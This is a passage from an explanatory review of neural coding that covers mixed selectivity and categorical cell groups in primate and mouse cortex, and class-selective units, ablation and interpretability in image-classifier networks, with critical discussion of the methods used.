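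The contrast was starker just after the image appeared. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an ordinary decoder identified the context with about 90% accuracy, but generalization across conditions was at chance. The form in which the area carried information about the context depended on the other variables, and the ordinary decoder alone would not have revealed this.

A high-dimensional code can still generalize. If four conditions sit at the corners of a square, with context along one side and reward along the other, both variables generalize, but a straight line cannot separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Lifting one corner slightly out of the plane makes that split possible without much harm to generalization. Bernardi and colleagues found a similar compromise in the brain. Across all 35 splits, linear decoders averaged 70% to 75% accuracy before the image appeared,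 depending on the area, and 88% or 89% afterwards. These averages were well above those of simulated codes that generalized equally well but had no nonlinear mixing.

Generalization does not make single cells easier to interpret, because rotating the square would mix the two variables in each cell without affecting a linear decoder. Few of the recorded cells responded to only one variable, and generalization did not depend particularly on those cells.

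Bernardi and colleagues also compared correct and error trials, using activity from before the image appeared. The table gives the average drop in accuracy for context on error trials, in percentage points, with the standard deviation of each estimate.

| Area | Generalization across conditions | Ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 6.9 ± 10.8 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 6.9 ± 3.0 | 6.3 ± 9.0 |
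| Anterior cingulate | 6.5 ± 3.1 | 5.3 ± 9.8 |

Only the falls in generalization were significant, and the researchers conclude that generalization is related to performance but ordinary decoding is not. However, in the two prefrontal areas, both measures fell by almost the same amount. They differed mainly in uncertainty, which was about three times as large for ordinary decoding, so the data do not show that ordinary decoding was unaffected.

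The balance between mixing and generalizing may shift with experience. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues recorded prefrontal activity while monkeys learned a new rule. The code was at first high-dimensional, with apparently random mixtures of task variables, then became low-dimensional and selective for the rule, and generalized to new stimuli. A similar change can happen within a single trial. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Prefrontal cells first represented the numbers and their order in detail, then the decision in a simpler form that generalized to new pairs. Prefrontal cells can therefore look mixed or selective depending on when researchers record them.

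### Mixing as protection against noise

Johnston and colleagues give a reason for mixing that does not depend on flexible linear readouts. For the same firing energy, the closest patterns in their codes are further apart when each unit combines more of the attributes (*O* out of *K*). The researchers convert this distance into an error rate for the best possible decoder. Let *s* be the square root of the energy divided by the standard deviation of each unit's noise, and let *M* be the number of patterns at the smallest distance from the correct one. The chance of an error is then roughly

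*M* × *Q*(*s*√(*O*/2*K*)),

where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed variable is more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. For three attributes with five values each and *s* = 9, the formula gives these results:

| Attributes per unit | Units | Closest patterns | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 75 | 12 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 124 | 1 in 80 million |

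Most of this very large improvement comes from mixing just two attributes. With full mixing, every wrong pattern is equally close to the correct one, so large errors are as likely as small ones. When energy is scarce and small errors matter less than large ones, codes with less mixing can do better. Johnston and colleagues also acknowledge that fully mixed codes may be hard to learn and to generalize from, the weakness that cross-condition tests reveal.

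Johnston and colleagues claim that mixing protects against noise, while Rigotti and colleagues consider it fragile, but the two groups are mostly concerned with different kinds of noise. Johnston and colleagues mainly consider noise that affects each cell after it has combined its inputs, which greater distances between patterns help to counter. Rigotti and colleagues are concerned about unrelated signals that enter the mixture. When Johnston and colleagues added noise to the inputs in their simulations, some highly mixed codes did worse than less mixed ones. Whether mixing makes a real circuit more reliable therefore depends on where most of the circuit's noise arises.

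To test their explanation, Johnston and colleagues looked for mixing in a task that did not require it. Monkeys sorted moving patterns into two categories and sometimes made an eye movement unrelated to the category. Of 61 cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in eye movements and decisions, 40 responded to the category or the eye movement separately, and 31 responded to particular combinations of the two. Chance alone would produce about 11 such combination responses if the four tests for combinations were independent and each used the reported threshold of 0.05. The mixing was probably real, but this doesn't show that it exists to improve reliability, because, as the researchers note, randomly connected cells with nonlinear responses produce mixtures anyway.

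### What can be decoded and what the brain uses

All these results depend on decoders that an experimenter trained using the correct answers. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* calls this the "experimenter-as-receiver" view of information and contrasts it with the "cortex-as-receiver" view, which concerns what the rest of the brain can do with the signals. The difference can be large. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* points out that a powerful decoder could classify pictures from activity in the retina, although classifying pictures is not the retina's main purpose.

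For example, Bernardi and colleagues trained an artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. Linear decoders could recover all 35 balanced splits of the digits from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%, although the network had to report only two of them. Only those two generalized across conditions, so in this simple case the stricter test, generalization, identified the information that the network needed.

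If an animal uses some information, researchers should usually find it easier to decode on correct trials than on error trials. According to *Decoding the Brain*, such a link between decoding and behavior makes it more likely that the brain uses the information but does not prove it. In the recall task, the nonlinear mixtures show this link because they weaken on error trials, but the identities of the objects do not show it. Yet a monkey could hardly do the task without remembering the objects, so the comparison can miss information that the brain uses if the mistake happens at a later step.

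A related measure, intersection information, is the part of a population's information that concerns both the stimulus and the animal's choice. *MINT*, a paper on software for such analyses, applies it to cells in the auditory cortex of mice that were telling tones apart. The measure is more specific than ordinary decoding, but it still relies on correlations. Cells could carry both kinds of information because they receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere.

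*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* shows how misleading such correlations can be. As monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, LIP activity seemed to track the accumulating evidence, and its fluctuations correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices. But temporarily inactivating LIP had no measurable effect on their decisions, while inactivating the middle temporal area, whose activity was less closely related to choices, severely impaired them. Other studies that inactivated LIP, or a larger region around it, found effects ranging from small biases to striking ones. LIP may contribute in some tasks, or other areas may compensate when it is inactivated.

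Inactivation is harder to interpret for a mixed code. Silencing prefrontal cells would remove their pure responses and their linear and nonlinear mixtures together, so if a monkey then failed the recall task, researchers could not tell which of these it had needed. A direct test of Rigotti and colleagues' explanation would have to disrupt the nonlinear part of the activity across many cells while leaving the objects and the task as easy to decode as before.

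## Whether cells fall into specialized groups

Rigotti and colleagues showed that prefrontal cells mix task variables, but they did not test whether each cell has its own mixture or many cells share a few standard ones. Neuroscientists call a population categorical if its cells fall into groups with similar tuning. In a categorical population, a label such as "choice cell" describes every member of a group, and studying one member reveals how the others respond. If tuning instead varies continuously from cell to cell, a label describes one cell at best. Neuroscientists have looked for groups in several parts of the cortex, with conflicting results.

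### Mixed cells can still form groups

A population can be categorically organized even when its cells have mixed selectivity, because mixed selectivity is a property of a single cell and categorical organization is a property of the population. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mixed selectivity that is categorical from mixed selectivity that is category-free.

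Suppose an experiment uses two pictures (*x* = +1 or −1) and two tasks (*y* = +1 or −1), and each cell's activity differs from its resting rate by *ax* + *by*. Each cell's weights, *a* and *b*, define an arrow in a plane. The table shows three possible populations of 100 cells.

| Population | Weights (*a*, *b*) | Mixed cells? | Categorical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 picture cells, 50 task cells | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | No | Yes |
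| 50 cells with each of two mixtures | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Yes | Yes |
| Every cell different | Arrows in all directions | Nearly all | No |

The second population consists of copies of the two units from the earlier example, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, so no cell identifies the picture by itself. But there are only two kinds of cell, so researchers who have studied one of each can predict the responses of the other 98. They can also average the responses within each group to reduce noise. In the third population, they would have to measure every cell.

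If we described the same experiment by *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, every cell in the second population would count as pure, but the two groups would remain.

Cells with identical tuning add no new dimension to a code, so a population with *k* groups of such cells has at most *k* dimensions, however many cells it has. In the worked example with eight pictures, a linear readout could make fewer than half of the possible groupings of the pictures from three groups of cells tuned to shape, color and size, but all of them from seven groups tuned to the products. A categorical population can therefore be as flexible as a random one if it has enough groups.

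### Are neighboring cells too similar?

In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) designed new tests of whether cells fall into groups. One test treats each cell's weights as a vector and measures the angles between that vector and its nearest neighbors. The researchers then compare these angles with those for artificial cells with random weights. If the real angles are smaller, the cells cluster more than chance predicts.

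If 100 arrows point in random directions on a plane, the average angle between an arrow and its nearest neighbor is 1.8°. If the arrows instead form two fans of 50, each 10° wide, the average is about 0.1°. Real experiments have more variables, so the arrows point in more dimensions, but the comparison works the same way.

Random weights do not always spread the arrows evenly, however. Suppose the weights are random but those for the task are typically ten times as large as those for the picture. About two-thirds of the arrows will then lie within 10° of the task axis, compared with 11% if both kinds of weight are equally large. These cells would look like a group of task specialists even though nothing divides them from the rest. A later version of the test, ePAIRS, avoids this mistake by drawing the artificial cells from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as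 the real weights.

A significant result does not prove that the cells form separate groups. If most cells have one strong weight and several weak ones, their arrows will bunch near the axes even if there are also cells with every intermediate mix of weights. Noise can also hide real groups, so a nonsignificant result does not rule them out. In the second population in the table, the two groups' values of *b* differ by 2. If the estimates of *b* have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 or more, the two peaks merge into one, and it takes many cells to detect the groups.

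### Parietal and orbitofrontal cortex

Raposo and colleagues applied their tests to the posterior parietal cortex of rats that made decisions using more than one sense. This region receives many kinds of input and contributes to many behaviors. The published dataset contains recordings from five rats. The researchers found no categories of cells. Task variables and the timing of responses seemed randomly distributed across the cells. The population's activity also occupied different dimensions during decisions than during movement. Raposo and colleagues concluded that a single network can serve both purposes, with its activity decoded according to what the animal currently needs.

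Results from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that helps animals choose between options, are mixed. In *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) analyzed 1,008 cells from two monkeys that chose between varying amounts of two juices. They averaged each cell's activity in several time windows for each type of trial (each combination of offers and choice). This gave 2,047 responses that depended on the type of trial. A clustering algorithm then grouped these responses without information about which variables they might represent. The researchers found that the code was categorical, with groups for the value of each juice on offer, the value of the chosen juice and which juice the monkey chose.

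However, Onken and colleagues grouped responses rather than cells. A cell that signaled the value of one juice early in the trial and the monkey's choice later would contribute responses to two groups. The responses could therefore be categorical even though the cell represented different variables at different times.

Onken and colleagues also showed that an older test for categories can produce false groups or miss real ones. Researchers calculate how much of a response each of two variables explains, then subtract one value from the other. If few of the differences are near zero, they conclude that separate groups of cells represent the two variables. The team simulated a population with one compact group and one long, curved group. When they chose variables at the two ends of the curved group, the test wrongly divided it in two. When they chose one variable for each group but placed the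 second off-center, the test missed the division between the groups.

Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) also reported categories of cells in rat orbitofrontal cortex. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* cites a 2019 rat study as evidence for cells tuned to confidence and reward during decisions.

Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, came to the opposite conclusion. Two monkeys saw an offer of up to eight drops of juice and could accept it by keeping their eyes on a point for several seconds. The researchers recorded 68 units in one monkey and 342 in the other, and estimated each unit's weights for the size of the offer, the choice to accept or reject it, and the expected reward. The weights for each variable were consistent with a normal distribution, whereas specialized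 units would have produced mostly weights close to zero and a few very large ones. Units that represented two or more variables were much more common than specialization would predict, and about as common as expected if each unit acquired its weights independently.

These results are good evidence against cells specialized for one variable. They are weaker evidence against groups of cells that share a mixture of variables, since Kimmel and colleagues mainly tested for single-variable specialists. Their task also had only one juice and one offer at a time, so it could not have shown the separate groups of cells for two juices that Onken and colleagues found.

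Whether units appear to fall into specialized groups can depend on which units are analyzed. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained 20 artificial networks on tasks similar to the juice experiment. Most units that responded to the task had mixed selectivity. When the researchers kept only the most strongly tuned units, the older test gave two clear peaks, and they concluded that these "expert" units were categorical.

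Selecting which units to analyze can produce such peaks by itself. Suppose two variables are uncorrelated and a unit qualifies only if one of them explains more than 90% of its activity. The other then explains less than 10%, so every qualifying unit falls into one of two well-separated peaks, even if the full population varies continuously. Correlated variables, which are common in choice tasks, weaken this effect but do not remove it.

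### Many cells from mouse cortex

Larger recordings from mice have not settled whether cells fall into specialized groups. In *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022) recorded 9,626 cells from 73 mice in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), part of the frontal cortex. Each mouse felt the position of a pole with its whiskers, waited 1.3 seconds for a sound and then licked left or right for water. The researchers summarized the time course of each cell's activity on left and right trials with 26 numbers. The ePAIRS test showed significant bunching among the cells (*p* < 0.001).

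The researchers then divided 7,340 cells that responded consistently into 94 clusters. Other clustering methods recovered 59 of these, which contained 74% of the cells, so the exact number of groups is uncertain. But an independent analysis of 29 mice that had performed the same task with a longer delay gave similar response patterns in similar proportions. Cells in the same cluster also tended to fluctuate together from trial to trial, even before a trial began, which suggests that they share connections or inputs.

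The cells that contributed most to representing the stimulus, the choice and the action had different response patterns. Yang and colleagues describe these groups as "largely segregated" but partially overlapping. The same cells seemed to signal both the choice and a gradual build-up of activity before the lick, so a group did not always correspond to one variable.

Posani, Wang and colleagues, in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, looked for groups across much more of the cortex. They used recordings that the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of research groups, had made from 43 cortical regions in mice. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the center of a screen. The preprint of November 2024 covers 13,733 cells and describes each one by its weights for eight variables:

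- the side and contrast of the image
- which side was more likely in the current block of trials
- the mouse's choice and whether it earned a reward
- wheel movement, whisker movement and licking

The researchers used an algorithm to divide each region's cells into clusters, then calculated a silhouette score, which is high when cells are close to others in their own cluster and far from those outside it. They compared this score with scores for artificial cells drawn from a normal distribution with the same averages, variances and correlations. They needed this comparison because a clustering algorithm will divide any set of points. In the primary visual cortex, some clusters that looked convincing in the real data also appeared among the artificial cells.

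Only three regions had significant groups: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary touch cortex that represents the upper limb. Clustering weakened from the sensory regions towards those involved in more complex cognition, with a rank correlation of −0.63. The researchers found nearly the same trend when they used average activity in 16 conditions instead of the eight weights.

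The groups in the sensory regions reflected more than sights or sounds. One group in the visual cortex combined the side of the image, its contrast and the mouse's choice. In the auditory cortex, reward and whisker movement mattered most for the clustering. These cells are both mixed and categorical. The news release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, describes cells in these regions as specialized, which is true only in the sense that many cells share similar tuning.

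Posani and colleagues found significant groups in two of four larger sets of regions, and in the cortex as a whole, when they pooled cells from regions that had no groups of their own. Regions therefore differ in their typical tuning even though the cells within each one vary continuously. Pooling also increases the number of cells, which makes weak groups easier to detect, so the larger sample may explain some of this effect. A fairer comparison would use the same number of cells from one region as from several.

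The study also found that regions with stronger clustering had activity patterns with fewer dimensions, as the argument about identical cells predicts. However, in every region, including the categorical ones, linear readouts could make more than 90% of the groupings tested. The mild clustering in sensory cortex evidently left enough variety for a flexible readout.

The conclusions of Posani and colleagues have held up in later versions of the study, which use more than 14,000 units. Nature published it in 2026 under a new title, "Rarely categorical and highly separable". This fits the results better than the earlier "always high-dimensional", because the number of dimensions varied considerably between regions while the success of linear readouts did not. Stefano Fusi, a senior author, said in the Zuckerman Institute's release that specialized cells exist but are exceptions.

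### Why the studies disagree

The results of Yang and colleagues and of Posani and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile, because both come from mice and overlapping brain regions. ALM lies within the secondary motor cortex, one of the regions where Posani and colleagues found no significant groups.

The number of cells probably explains part of the difference. Yang and colleagues clustered 7,340 cells from ALM alone, more than half as many as the preprint covers for the entire cortex. Posani and colleagues tested regions with as few as 50 suitable cells, and only about 20 of the 43 regions had that many. They also used a strict significance threshold because they tested many regions. They could easily have missed small or noisy groups, whereas with thousands of cells even slight clustering becomes significant. The *p*-value from ALM shows that the cells were not randomly scattered, but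 it doesn't measure how distinct the groups were.

However, limited data cannot easily explain why clustering weakens steadily from sensory to cognitive regions. Posani and colleagues found similar results when they changed the threshold for including cells. Having too few cells also wouldn't obviously produce this trend by itself, unless the cells in cognitive regions were fewer or noisier.

The tasks differed too. In the whisker task, a delay separated the stimulus from the lick, so cells active at different times could form groups for the stimulus, the choice and the action. In the wheel task, the mouse could respond while the image was still on the screen, so these events overlapped more. Yang and colleagues also grouped cells by the detailed timing of their activity, whereas Posani and colleagues mostly added up each cell's response to a variable over the trial. Two cells that respond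 to the choice at different moments could therefore be in different groups in the first analysis but look identical in the second. When Posani and colleagues included timing, the trend across the cortex remained, with a rank correlation of −0.67. Timing is therefore a less likely explanation for the trend, but it could still matter in ALM.

The answer also depends on which variables researchers test. Cells that form one group for eight variables might split into several groups, or spread out continuously, if researchers added a ninth. The mice in the wheel task did not have to tell many shapes or sounds apart, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether cells form groups for those features. Fusi and colleagues told The Transmitter that cells might also respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

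The way researchers find cells can bias the answer in the other direction, toward specialists. Liam Paninski, the study's other senior author, points out that researchers who lower a single electrode into the brain may overlook quieter cells that respond to a range of stimuli. Modern probes record many cells at once and miss fewer. Overlooking quieter cells could explain why some older studies found so many specialists, but it could not explain the groups in ALM, because Yang and colleagues used probes that recorded dozens of cells at a time.

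Anatomy could provide a more direct test. Frontal cells that send output to different brain areas often carry different information, so researchers could first sort cells by their connections or molecular type and then compare their tuning. Yang and colleagues took a step toward this by tracing inputs to ALM from the touch cortex, the opposite hemisphere and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Each input reached all the functional groups, but with different strengths, and the cells' task tuning depended most on the thalamus.

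Cell types can differ on average without forming separate clusters. If two equally common types differ by one standard deviation in their weights for choice, guessing a cell's type from that weight alone is correct only 69% of the time. An anatomical label would then help predict what a thousand such cells do together, but would not predict well what any one of them does.

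## Class-selective units in image classifiers

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and remove any of them, so they can check whether the units that are easiest to label are also the ones the network needs. This is harder in animals, where neuroscientists can record only a sample of the cells and can rarely silence just one. Researchers have run this check most often on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most of these networks are convolutional, meaning that each layer applies a set of learned filters at every position in the image. Researchers usually count one filter, with its responses at all positions, as one unit.

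### The class selectivity index

A common measure of selectivity is adapted from neuroscience. Researchers average a unit's activity over the test images of each class and calculate

*SI* = (*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ),

where *μ*ₘₐₓ is the average for the unit's preferred class and *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ is the average for all the other classes together. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

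A unit can score high without identifying a single class. Suppose there are ten classes, and a unit's average activity is 3 for two of them and 0 for the other eight. Then *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ is 3/9, or about 0.33, and the index is 2.67/3.33 = 0.8, but the unit's activity leaves two classes equally likely. When there are more classes, a unit can respond to many of them and still score high. If a unit responds equally to *k* of *C* classes and not at all to the others, its index is (*C* − *k*)/(*C* + *k* − 2). A unit that responds to 50 of 1,000 equally common classes therefore scores 0.91, although its precision for any one of them is 2%.

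A low score can also be misleading. In the worked example with eight pictures, the unit for squares would score only 0.4 (counting "off" as 0), but it carries nearly twice as much information about which picture is present as a unit that responds to only one picture.

The index also ignores differences between images of the same class. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested several measures of selectivity on AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 photo classes. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units analyzed scored above 0.9 on the index. A unit in another layer scored 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed Monarch butterflies. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images in the test set did not activate the unit. When the activation threshold was low enough to include most of the Monarch images,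 almost all the images above it showed something else.

Gale and colleagues, including Bowers, conclude that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their result depends heavily on the rarity of butterflies, which appeared in less than 0.2% of the images. At the unit's best threshold, its hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 82 percentage points. If half of the images had shown butterflies, the unit would have been right 91% of the time at that threshold.

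### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether selective units matter more to a network than other units do. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for ten classes of small photos and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They removed each unit by fixing its activity at zero, then measured how much the network's overall error on test images increased. (Fixing units at their average activity did more damage, so the choice of method matters.)

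In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the network for small photos it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to be less important. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which counts information a unit carries about several classes.

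Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalized well to new images depended less on individual units. They trained 200 networks on the same photos and removed growing numbers of units in random order. The five networks that generalized best withstood the removals better than the five that generalized worst. Batch normalization, a training technique that rescales units' activity, made networks more robust to removals. It also lowered the units' selectivity while increasing the information each carried about the class. The researchers concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying a network by focusing on them may be misleading.

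In reply, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing single units affected accuracy on each class. They used a version of AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. An average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, so these two classes account for roughly half of it. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

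With 365 classes, the worst drop will look large for almost any disturbance, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test after rotating the layer's activity to random axes, removing one axis at a time. The worst drops were smaller than those from removing the original units. The single units in these networks are therefore a special set of axes, at least compared with random ones.

The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units tends to do less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it does more damage to the class that suffers most. Selectivity is therefore a better guide to which class is damaged most than to the total damage. A classifier that used a unit's selectivity for every class correctly predicted the most damaged class for only 38% of units, though this is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

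### Object units in a network for scenes

A unit that responds to beds is useful for recognizing several kinds of rooms, so classes may be the wrong conditions to test. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked instead for units that respond to objects, parts, materials and colors. Their method, network dissection, marks the image regions where a unit's activity is in its top 1% and compares them with the regions that a separate network has labeled with each of 1,825 concepts. The score for a concept is the area in both sets of regions divided by the area in either. The researchers label each unit with its highest-scoring concept and count scores above 4% as matches.

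The method was applied to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on the same 365 kinds of places. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors, although the training labels were only for places. One unit matched airplanes with a score of 9%.

A unit can get these scores even when most of the area it marks doesn't show the concept. If the concept and the unit's marked regions each cover 1% of the total image area, a score of 4% means that only about 8% of the marked area shows the concept, and a score of 9% means that about 17% does. The airplane unit did better at classifying whole images. With a single threshold, it distinguished ImageNet's airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy when both groups counted equally.

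By this standard, the butterfly unit is an even better detector, although Gale and colleagues tested it only on images the network had classified correctly. The two teams disagree more about what counts as a "detector" than about how the units behave.

Bau and colleagues then removed units to test whether the network used them. The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on other images, which avoids the selection error that Gerken and colleagues found in their film study.

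| Units left in the layer | Ski resort against all other classes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The other classes showed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, close to chance, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

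These numbers also give a rough idea of how many classes share a unit. If each of 365 classes has 20 important units out of 512, the average unit is important to about 14 classes (365 × 20 / 512). The cutoff of 20 is arbitrary, but even with four units per class the average would be nearly three. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a concept were the ones important to many classes. The layer therefore resembles the attribute code in the worked example, where units are fairly selective for snow or trees but the code for ski resorts is distributed.

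### Why removing one unit may do nothing

A network may work without a particular unit because other units carry the same information. Suppose ten units respond only to ski resorts, and the network recognizes a ski resort if any four of them are active. Removing one unit changes nothing, although each one identifies the class perfectly. Now suppose instead that 200 units each contribute slightly to every class. Removing one changes almost nothing, but no single unit identifies any class. An experimenter who removes one unit and sees little or no effect therefore cannot tell whether the network's code is selective or distributed.

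Removing several units together can distinguish class-selective units from shared ones. If the experimenter removes all ten ski resort units, the network fails only on ski resorts. Removing ten of the 200 shared units should have a small effect on many classes.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a unit is unimportant because it is not selective. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes two units that each carry no information about the class but together determine it completely, like units B and C in the product code. Neither unit would look selective, but losing either would reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

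Redundancy differs between networks. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports experiments on models that answer questions about images, with pictures that contradict what the models learned in training. Removing a whole group of attention heads, which pass information between positions in the input, changed some of the answers. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of these answers stayed the same whichever single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% did, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

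### Removing groups of units

Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy for a given class. Accuracy for that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by over 40 after ten, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) similarly found that removing class-specific neurons from an audio model affected their own classes more than random removal did.

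Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether the units from which a class is easiest to decode are also the ones the network uses. They sorted the units in each layer of four image classifiers into 16 equal groups by how selective they were for a class and how active they were overall. Linear readouts decoded the class best from groups that strongly preferred it and from groups that strongly preferred other classes. But removing the group that was both most selective for the class and most active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, this lowered the correct answer, "bookcase", by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes. The class could be decoded well from many selective groups whose removal did little harm.

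Part of this result may reflect the size of the disturbance, because setting a very active unit to zero changes a layer more than silencing a quiet one. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this problem by comparing the removal of whole blocks of layers with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block had computed. The rest of the network partly compensated for a missing block, and this compensation depended on the block's content rather than on the size of the change. A similar control could show how much of the effect in Hayne and colleagues' most active groups was due to the selectivity of those groups.

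Stimulating a group of selective units can also be enough to produce a response. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model in which units with similar tuning lie close together, as they do in parts of the visual cortex. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired the model's recognition of faces. Stimulating 15% of the face-selective units instead made the model report a face for nearly every picture.

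### Training networks to be less selective

Removing units from a finished network cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. A classifier normally learns by reducing a measure of its errors, called the loss. They changed this to

loss = classification error − *α* × average *SI*,

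so that a positive *α* rewards class selectivity and a negative one penalizes it.

An 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6% when training neither rewarded nor penalized selectivity. A moderate penalty reduced selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. Accuracy was back to about its original level when selectivity reached 0.12, and stronger penalties lowered it further. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and a strong reward reduced it to about 25%. In a network trained on small photos from ten classes, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only two percentage points in accuracy.

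Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty on single-unit selectivity had only moved that selectivity into weighted sums of units. They searched for the sums with the highest class selectivity and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the network had not simply rotated its code. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest possible selectivity hardly changed, probably because the output layer must still be able to separate the classes.

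Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their evidence is stronger than the ablation results because their networks learned to work without class selectivity. But the units in the original networks were not very selective. A unit with a score of 0.35 responds only about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the others on average, and at 0.22 the ratio is 1.6. The penalty also applied to selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow or wheels. A unit that responds to snow in many kinds of scenes already has fairly low class selectivity, so the experiment does not show that a network can do without such readable units.

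Dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training, affects class-selective units more directly. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing a single unit did much less damage to any one class, and far fewer units matched a concept in network dissection. Overall accuracy was two points lower. The training method therefore affects how readable a unit is, even when the task stays the same.

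### Single units against learned directions

Zhou and colleagues compared units only with random directions, but directions learned from a layer's activity might be easier to interpret than either. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, latest version March 2026). They ran three experiments with 481 people, of whom 392 passed the attention checks and met the other requirements.

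In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Experiment | Network | Single neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, similar subjects | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
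| III, similar subjects | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In Experiment I, participants could sometimes succeed without recognizing the pattern. If all the weakly activating images showed monkeys, for instance, they could choose the image without a monkey. In the other two experiments, the researchers matched the subject matter of the two sets of images as closely as they could, although they think this only partly solved the problem.

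Learned directions were easier to interpret than single neurons in all three experiments, but single neurons were often interpretable too. If people either recognized the pattern or guessed, the results of Experiment II imply that they recognized it in about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with directions. Directions became easier to interpret in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 when participants judged directions, but not when they judged neurons. Its directions were also spread over more neurons, which may explain why its advantage did not appear in tests of single neurons.

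However, the test measures only what the strongest responses have in common. For each neuron, the researchers drew the nine images from the top 150 of 50,000, so a unit like the butterfly detector could score very well even if it missed most butterflies. They found each direction by splitting the activity evoked by a neuron's top 300 images into ten components and choosing one. Part of a mixed set is likely to look more uniform than the whole, so this method may have favored the directions. Colin and colleagues suggest next testing directions learned from a full layer's activity.

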